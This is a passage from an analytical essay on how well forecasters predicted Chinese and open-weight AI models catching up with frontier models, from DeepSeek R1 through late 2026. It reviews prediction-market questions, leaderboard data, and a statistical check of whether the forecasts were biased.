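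Those two models came out 16 months apart. The delay is close to 24 months if counted from the end of GPT-4's training, about seven months before its release, but Carlini's text refers to the release. A 24-month delay after o1-preview would have put an open equivalent in September 2026. In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated a delay of about a year, and its researchers thought the gap might shrink. Their estimate was closer, but R1 arrived even sooner.

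Others had expected open models to catch up sooner than they did. In a memo that leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting advantage, against open-source developers. Ten months later, the programmer Simon Willison listed several new models that competed with GPT-4 and was disappointed that none of them had open weights. The first open-weight model to match GPT-4 came 14 months after the memo. A forecaster who concluded from the memo that open models would soon catch up would have been too early about GPT-4 but about right for o1.

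After R1's release, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute claimed that it had been foreseeable, and there were earlier signs. In mid-2024, Alibaba's Qwen models took three of the top ten places on Hugging Face's new ranking of open models, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Chinese AI models storm Hugging Face's LLM chatbot benchmark leaderboard*. By September 2024, a trader in Manifold's *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?* had called DeepSeek's model the "clear leader in cost-efficiency".

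Other evidence pointed the other way. HKU Business School's *China-U.S. Competition in Large Language Models* compared 16 models in the first half of 2024. The best Chinese model, Baidu's ERNIE Bot 4, came fifth in English and did not beat GPT-4. Given all this evidence, a careful forecaster in the autumn of 2024 could have defended a probability well above 24% for RAND's question, perhaps 40% or 50%, but near-certainty would have been hard to defend. The right signs are easy to pick out in hindsight.

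### What the China sceptics had claimed

Most written opinions about China had no probability or deadline, so their meaning is easy to dispute afterwards. For example, Nathan Barnard wrote in *China-AI forecasts* (2024) that without major political reforms China was "very unlikely" to mount a meaningful challenge to American and allied companies in the race for transformative AI. By transformative AI, he meant AI powerful enough to change the world as much as an industrial revolution.

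Barnard argued that a poor country can grow quickly by adopting technology that others have developed, but that getting rich requires new companies that compete at the frontier. Few countries have managed this in the past 70 years. Of the 53 rich countries and territories that are not oil states or very small, he counted only two that were not democracies and none without basic rule by law. He thought China could probably compete for leadership in AI if it became rich, but doubted that it would become rich under its current system.

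R1 doesn't refute this, because it matched o1 four months after o1-preview but did not take the lead. It also fits the first half of the argument, that adopting a known technology is the easy part. But it weakens the link between national income and AI. One company with enough chips and good researchers got close to the frontier while China was still a middle-income country, and R1-Zero's training method was an original contribution. A forecaster who used Barnard's growth argument to predict the lag would have greatly overestimated it.

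*Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, published on the forum LessWrong in 2025, accuses the forum's community of systematically underestimating China and refusing to admit it. Its evidence is a short list of quotations, and his post is one of the sources. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, had said on a podcast that there was "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries. A user called Eva_B had written that China had neither the resources nor the desire to compete with the United States on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

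These quotations are about different things. A company's release of a strong chatbot doesn't settle whether China wants to race for AGI. One commenter said that Eliezer Yudkowsky's quotation, also on the list, was about the Chinese government preferring narrow AI that it could control, and R1 is little evidence about that either. R1 counts more against Eva_B's remark about resources, and against Leahy's about risk if it meant that Chinese models would not matter.

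Leahy replied that his remark had been true when he made it two years earlier, because only American companies were pushing the race then. He said the criticism was like blaming the 2008 recession on someone who had said in 2006 that there was no recession. This is a fair defence of a description of the present, but a weaker one of a statement about risk, since people usually ask about risk to know what might happen next.

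The journalist Garrison Lovely, also on the list, objected that the post had quoted him out of context. He had criticised a report to the US Congress for offering no evidence that China was racing towards AGI, but had added that he wasn't claiming the opposite. He pointed out that V3 and R1 had not advanced the frontier, though they might have advanced what was possible at a given cost. He also conceded that part of a comment he had shared, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, had not held up well, and that DeepSeek had made the Chinese government more interested in AGI.

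The post's author asked Lovely what would change his mind, and Lovely suggested a dramatic step, such as bringing a large share of the country's computing power into state-run projects. The author replied that China had caught up whether or not anyone called it a race. By then they were arguing about different claims, and only the author's was about how fast capabilities spread.

Gwern's view of China as a fast follower had also met objections before R1. In *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower*, a commenter argued that Gwern had passed on a distorted version of what the physicist Steve Hsu reported from a 2024 trip to China. Hsu had found scientists and investors there quietly confident that China would not fall far behind in the race for AGI, even if it might not fully catch up in chipmaking.

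The list in the LessWrong post is also a poor sample. Its author looked for bad predictions, named one open-minded post as a contrast, and left out forecasts such as the 83% on Metaculus. The list can show that some prominent people were wrong or careless, but not how common their view was.

In the strongest reply to the post, someone accepted that China was following fast and asked whether anyone had said it couldn't. Perhaps few people had said so outright, but in November 2024 RAND's forecasters gave a Chinese model only about a 25% chance of reaching at least a tie for third place within a year.

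## What forecasters said afterwards, and whether the errors lean one way

After January 2025, everyone who forecast how soon Chinese or open-weight models would catch up knew about R1. They may have corrected for it, or overcorrected and expected more such models than appeared. Most of the later forecasting questions were about leaderboards, and hardly anyone seems to have asked about the price of a fixed capability. Forecasts made since R1 can therefore be used to check for bias about catching up, but not about prices.

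### Four questions from March 2025

On 12 March 2025, seven weeks after R1's release, Metaculus' *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all Anthropic* (2025) asked whether a Chinese model would be ahead of every Anthropic model on Chatbot Arena at the end of that month. The crowd gave this a 65% chance, and it happened. Metaculus asked the same question about OpenAI's models, which the crowd gave a 26% chance, and Google's, which it gave 25%, and neither happened. A fourth question, about xAI, also resolved No, but the crowd's forecast isn't known, so it can't be scored.

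The crowd was on the right side of 50% all three times, so these questions give no sign of a lean in either direction. They were fairly easy, though, because with 19 days to go a forecaster could look at the current leaderboard and only had to guess what companies might release in that time. In mid-April, Good Judgment Open (2025) still listed Google, OpenAI and xAI as the top three organisations.

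The 65% is also less solid than it looks. Metaculus scores a forecast of p on an event that happens as

score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

so a forecast of 50% earns 0. A forecast of 65% would have earned about +38, but the crowd's score on the Anthropic question was −28.7, which fits a forecast of 41%. The forecast may have risen during the day, after the moment at which Metaculus scored it. For the other two questions the difference is small. For instance, Metaculus' score on the Google question fits 27% instead of 25%.

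The forecasters may have been programs, or bots, rather than people. That quarter, Metaculus ran a forecasting contest for bots with 424 questions, many of them open only briefly. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google questions opened and closed on the same day and allowed bots. Metaculus required bots in such contests to comment on every question, and the 32 forecasters on the xAI question left 83 comments. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the March questions were part of the contest.

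If they did, the results are weak evidence of how people reacted to R1. Wilson and Bash, who analysed the contest for Metaculus, found that a team of the best bots did clearly worse than a team of ten professional forecasters on the 96 questions both had answered. Metaculus also told its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sensible for most questions, but a bot that applied it to a field where the status quo rarely lasts a year would show the bias at issue.

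### Who would be first

In December 2024, Good Judgment Open's forecasters gave all the organisations not on their list, including every Chinese one, about an 11% chance together of having the top-ranked large language model the following May. A year later, *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (Good Judgment Open, 2025) asked about 13 November 2026. In January 2026 the crowd gave Google 41%, OpenAI 20%, xAI 14%, Anthropic 13% and a Chinese organisation 10%. R1 had therefore hardly changed the crowd's view of China's chances of ranking first, even though the new question gave Chinese developers more time.

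The event given a 10% chance didn't happen. In ITHome's table for the week of 13 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first on Arena with 1526 points, and another Google model was second. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 20th with 1487. It was 22nd in ITHome's table of 30 November.

People betting on which model would be first at the end of 2025 also doubted it would be a Chinese one. On a copy of a Manifold market, *What organization will top the LLM leaderboards on LMArena* (2025), Google stood at 44%, OpenAI at 26% and DeepSeek at 4%. In another, *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?*, Google was at 82% that December and Alibaba's Qwen at 1%. No Chinese model took the lead in 2025. Google was first in mid-November and, according to Good Judgment Open (2026), also on 5 February 2026.

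These forecasters could be badly wrong about which company tops the leaderboards without being wrong about how fast AI capability spreads. A copy of a Polymarket page, *Which company has the best AI model end of March?* (2025), shows Google with a 79% chance of leading at the end of March 2026 and Anthropic with 3.6%. But Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* puts Anthropic first that month, with 1,503 points. One American company apparently overtook another, which traders had considered very unlikely.

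The annual State of AI report made a bolder prediction in 2025, that a Chinese developer would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard within a year. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades this a "Hit", because Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's web development board in July 2026. But the prediction failed by the standard State of AI had set before the grading, which was that the lead should cover broad capability and that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". The narrow win was also brief, since ITHome listed Kimi K3 in 19th place for front-end development by mid-November.

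The report's grade for its 2024 prediction that an open-source model would surpass o1 was also generous. It counted the prediction as a hit because R1 scored higher than o1 on the 2024 AIME, MATH-500 and SWE-bench Verified, but the leads were only 0.3 to 0.9 points. Both grades make fast diffusion look more predictable than it was. Because the predictions have no probabilities attached, the report's record since 2018 (33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses) can't show whether its forecasters were too confident.

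### The line that reached zero on 3 December 2026

In mid-2026 Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the lag of open-weight models on the Intelligence Index (Dborin 2026, *Prediction*). The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero, meaning parity, around 3 December 2026.

It didn't happen. The scores over the year also show how poor a guide the gap in points was on any single day:

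| Date in 2026 | Best open-weight score | Best closed score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 54 | 60 | 6 |
| Middle of the year | 51 | 60 | 9 |
| Late October, old version | 55 | 58 | 3 |
| Late October, version 5 | 46 | 58 | 12 |
| Mid-November, version 5 | 46 | 65 | 19 |

The April figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and the mid-year figures come from FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026). The best open-weight score fell from 54 in April to 51 in the middle of the year, evidently because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests.

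By late October, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* had given Moonshot's model 55 points, three behind Claude Opus 5.5. That could have suggested Dborin's line was about to come true, but nobody could download the model yet. By the time Moonshot published the weights, Artificial Analysis had moved to version 5 of its test, which PYMNTS reported it had rebuilt so that developers can't train on most of it. On that version the gap was 12 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 soon widened it.

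On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the gap at 11 to 12 points, which seems to leave out the closed models released in November. It also reported a lag of 93 days on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, a separate estimate of general capability from the same company's tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro took those 93 days to match an American model, so the lag was longer by 3 December. Adding the 41 days since Moonshot's launch on 23 October gives 134 days, while adding only the time since the weights were released gives about 122. Unless a better open-weight model came out in November, the lag was therefore at least four months on the day it was supposed to vanish.

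Dborin himself had not fully believed the headline trend. He repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed just under five months. Open-weight models had narrowed the gap in coding from 15 months to one or two, but had fallen further behind on most other tests. A forecaster who ignored the headline trend and assumed the average lag wouldn't change would have come close.

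### When China reaches Mythos

In April 2026, Sentinel, a forecasting group that looks for early signs of global catastrophes, estimated when an open-source model would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Its forecasters' average estimate was 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. That is a lag of about eight months, longer than most lags measured at the time, except those on private benchmarks.

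By early December 2026, whether an open-weight model had reached "Mythos-level" depended on what the term means. Moonshot's own results, which ITHome reproduces, compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Fable 5.1, a later relative of Mythos. The Chinese model leads by 65.7% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, but trails on two security tests, by 74.7 to 83.0 and by 20.7 to 30.4. An open-weight model probably matched Mythos in general ability about six weeks before Sentinel's date, but there is no good evidence that one has matched it in security skills, the field in which Mythos stood out.

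Part of the security gap is deliberate. According to Metro Libre, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training, and the published model solves 81% of the problems on an internal test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. Anyone forecasting the spread of a dangerous capability therefore has to guess both what developers can build and what they will choose to leave out.

Later in the year, Sentinel gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by March 2027. That is just above the best closed model's score in April 2026, so the forecast again allows for a lag of most of a year. When a reader asked whether the two forecasts were consistent, a Sentinel forecaster replied that they were, but that a chip shortage in China could stop the trend. FutureSearch gives an open-weight model a 35% to 45% chance of leading a broad leaderboard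 at some point in 2027, and a 13% chance of leading for at least a quarter of the days that year. The deadlines for these Sentinel and FutureSearch forecasts haven't passed.

### Six questions taken together

Three forecasts from before R1 had clear probabilities and clear answers. The crowd gave 43% to a cut of two-thirds in OpenAI's GPT-4 price, 30% to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question on a Chinese model in the top three, and 83% to a frontier laboratory in China. All three happened. If the forecasts were calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of that was

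0.43 × 0.30 × 0.83 = 0.107

or about 11%. That is suggestive, but one set of calibrated forecasts in nine would look the same. For the three questions from March 2025 with known probabilities, the expected number of Yes answers was 0.65 + 0.26 + 0.25, or about 1.2, and there was one. Over all six, calibrated forecasters would have expected 2.7 and got 4. Four or more would come up about 23% of the time.

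To see what this says about bias, you need to compare it with what biased forecasters would have got. Suppose the crowd always underpredicts, so that the true odds of each event are three times the odds it gives. A forecast of 30% then means a real chance of 56%, which is a serious error. The probabilities of what actually happened are:

| Questions | If calibrated | If true odds are three times higher |
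|---|---|---|
| Before R1: Yes, Yes, Yes | 11% | 37% |
| March 2025: Yes, No, No | 36% | 21% |
| All six | 3.9% | 7.5% |

The six results are about twice as likely under the bias as under good calibration. Someone who started at 50% on each should now put about 66% on the bias, which is far from proof. Using 41% for the Anthropic question, as its score implies, raises the ratio from 2 to about 2.5. Adding the question of whether a Chinese model would be in first place in November 2026, which had a 10% forecast and did not happen, lowers the ratio again.

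The ratio also depends on counting the March questions as three separate pieces of evidence. They probably count for less, because they come from one leaderboard on one day and a single strong Chinese release could have turned all of them to Yes. The earlier three are closer to independent, because a price announcement in 2023, a training run by 2024 and a leaderboard in January 2025 have little to do with each other. Those three alone favour the bias by more than 3 to 1.

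There don't seem to be enough questions to settle whether the bias is real. If it were real and as large as this, it would take about 20 independent questions with forecasts near 30% before the evidence favoured it by 20 to 1.

### How the record misleads

A closing forecast is often worthless as a test. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024) opened when OpenAI was first and closed eleven months later, in November 2025, with Google at 93%. Google won, but by then anyone could look up who was leading. Struct, a site that lists trades on betting markets, shows the last trades on whether a Chinese model would rank first in 2025 at 99.9 cents for No, but the 893 traders may have thought something quite different in February. A fair test would use the forecast from a date fixed in advance, or an average over the question's life, but many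 surviving copies of these forecasts include neither.

A question with a deadline can also settle as Yes at any time, but as No only at the deadline. If people ask in 2023 whether various things will happen before 2028, anyone who collects the settled questions in 2025 will find too many Yes answers and conclude that forecasters underestimated the pace of change. All three of the earlier questions settled early, but their deadlines have since passed, so their results can be counted. The same forecasters' 30% for a frontier open-source model in January 2028 can't be scored yet.

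Events also affect which questions people ask. Good Judgment Open's list of December 2024 named Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and left Chinese companies under "another organization". Its list of November 2025 had a separate entry for a Chinese organisation and none for Meta. Before R1, few people thought to ask how a Chinese developer would do, so some surprises of that period have no forecast to compare them with. Afterwards, question writers asked whether a Chinese model would take first place, which was the most dramatic possibility. The answer to that question can be No even if capability spreads very fast, because a developer can stay three months behind the leader for years without overtaking it.

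Anyone who picks the questions afterwards already knows the answers. The three earlier questions are a reasonable choice because they have numbers and official answers, but the result depends on which questions are chosen. The seven Metaculus forecasters on GPT-4's price in January 2025 had a median below $1 per million tokens, but OpenAI's own price fell more slowly than that. Including their forecast would weaken the case for a bias. Including the 85% forecast on a frontier laboratory in a non-democracy would strengthen it a little, although developments in China probably settled both that question and the one about a Chinese laboratory.

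And leaderboards are noisy. Twentieth place sounds far behind, but Arena's points work like chess ratings, and a lead of 39 points means that voters prefer the leader about 56% of the time:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.56

In mid-November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked four places below Kimi K3, the older model from which Moonshot had built it, although it did much better than K3 on Arena's measure of agent work. Its score in the ranking had a margin of error of 10 points, and only 14 points separated third place from tenth. Luck of this size can easily make a good forecast about rank turn out wrong. It would matter less for questions about when a model reaches a fixed score on a fixed test.

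### Forecasts of AI progress in general

If forecasters habitually underestimate AI, they should also underestimate it on questions unrelated to catching up. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the coming year, and Epoch AI compared the median answers with the results. The respondents were not sceptical of AI as a group, since about half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

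| Measure, end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
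| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Five of the seven forecasts were too low, but two of those were nearly exact. Even if each forecast were equally likely to be too low or too high, at least five of seven would miss in the same direction about 45% of the time. The crowd predicted benchmark scores well, except for one large miss on Cybench. Some respondents had ignored the existing trend on that benchmark, and some expected companies to hide high scores on a test of hacking.

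The forecasts were least accurate for revenue. The starting value was out of date because it used OpenAI's figure from August 2024, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold from the correct starting value of $6.4 billion. Tripling would have given $19.2 billion. Respondents were also overconfident about revenue. The optional ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer did so 58% of the time for revenue, compared with 70% to 87% for the five benchmarks.

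OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was running, and the best score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median from after it was about 10% above. People had overcorrected, but the later forecasts were much closer.

A forecast of when an open-weight model will reach some score combines the date a closed model gets there with the lag after that. According to this survey, people who follow AI closely predict benchmark scores at the frontier fairly well a year ahead, so if their forecasts of diffusion are too slow, the error is more likely to be in the lag. RAND's question isolates the lag better than most, because a leaderboard rank compares models with their rivals at the time and doesn't depend on how fast the whole field is moving.
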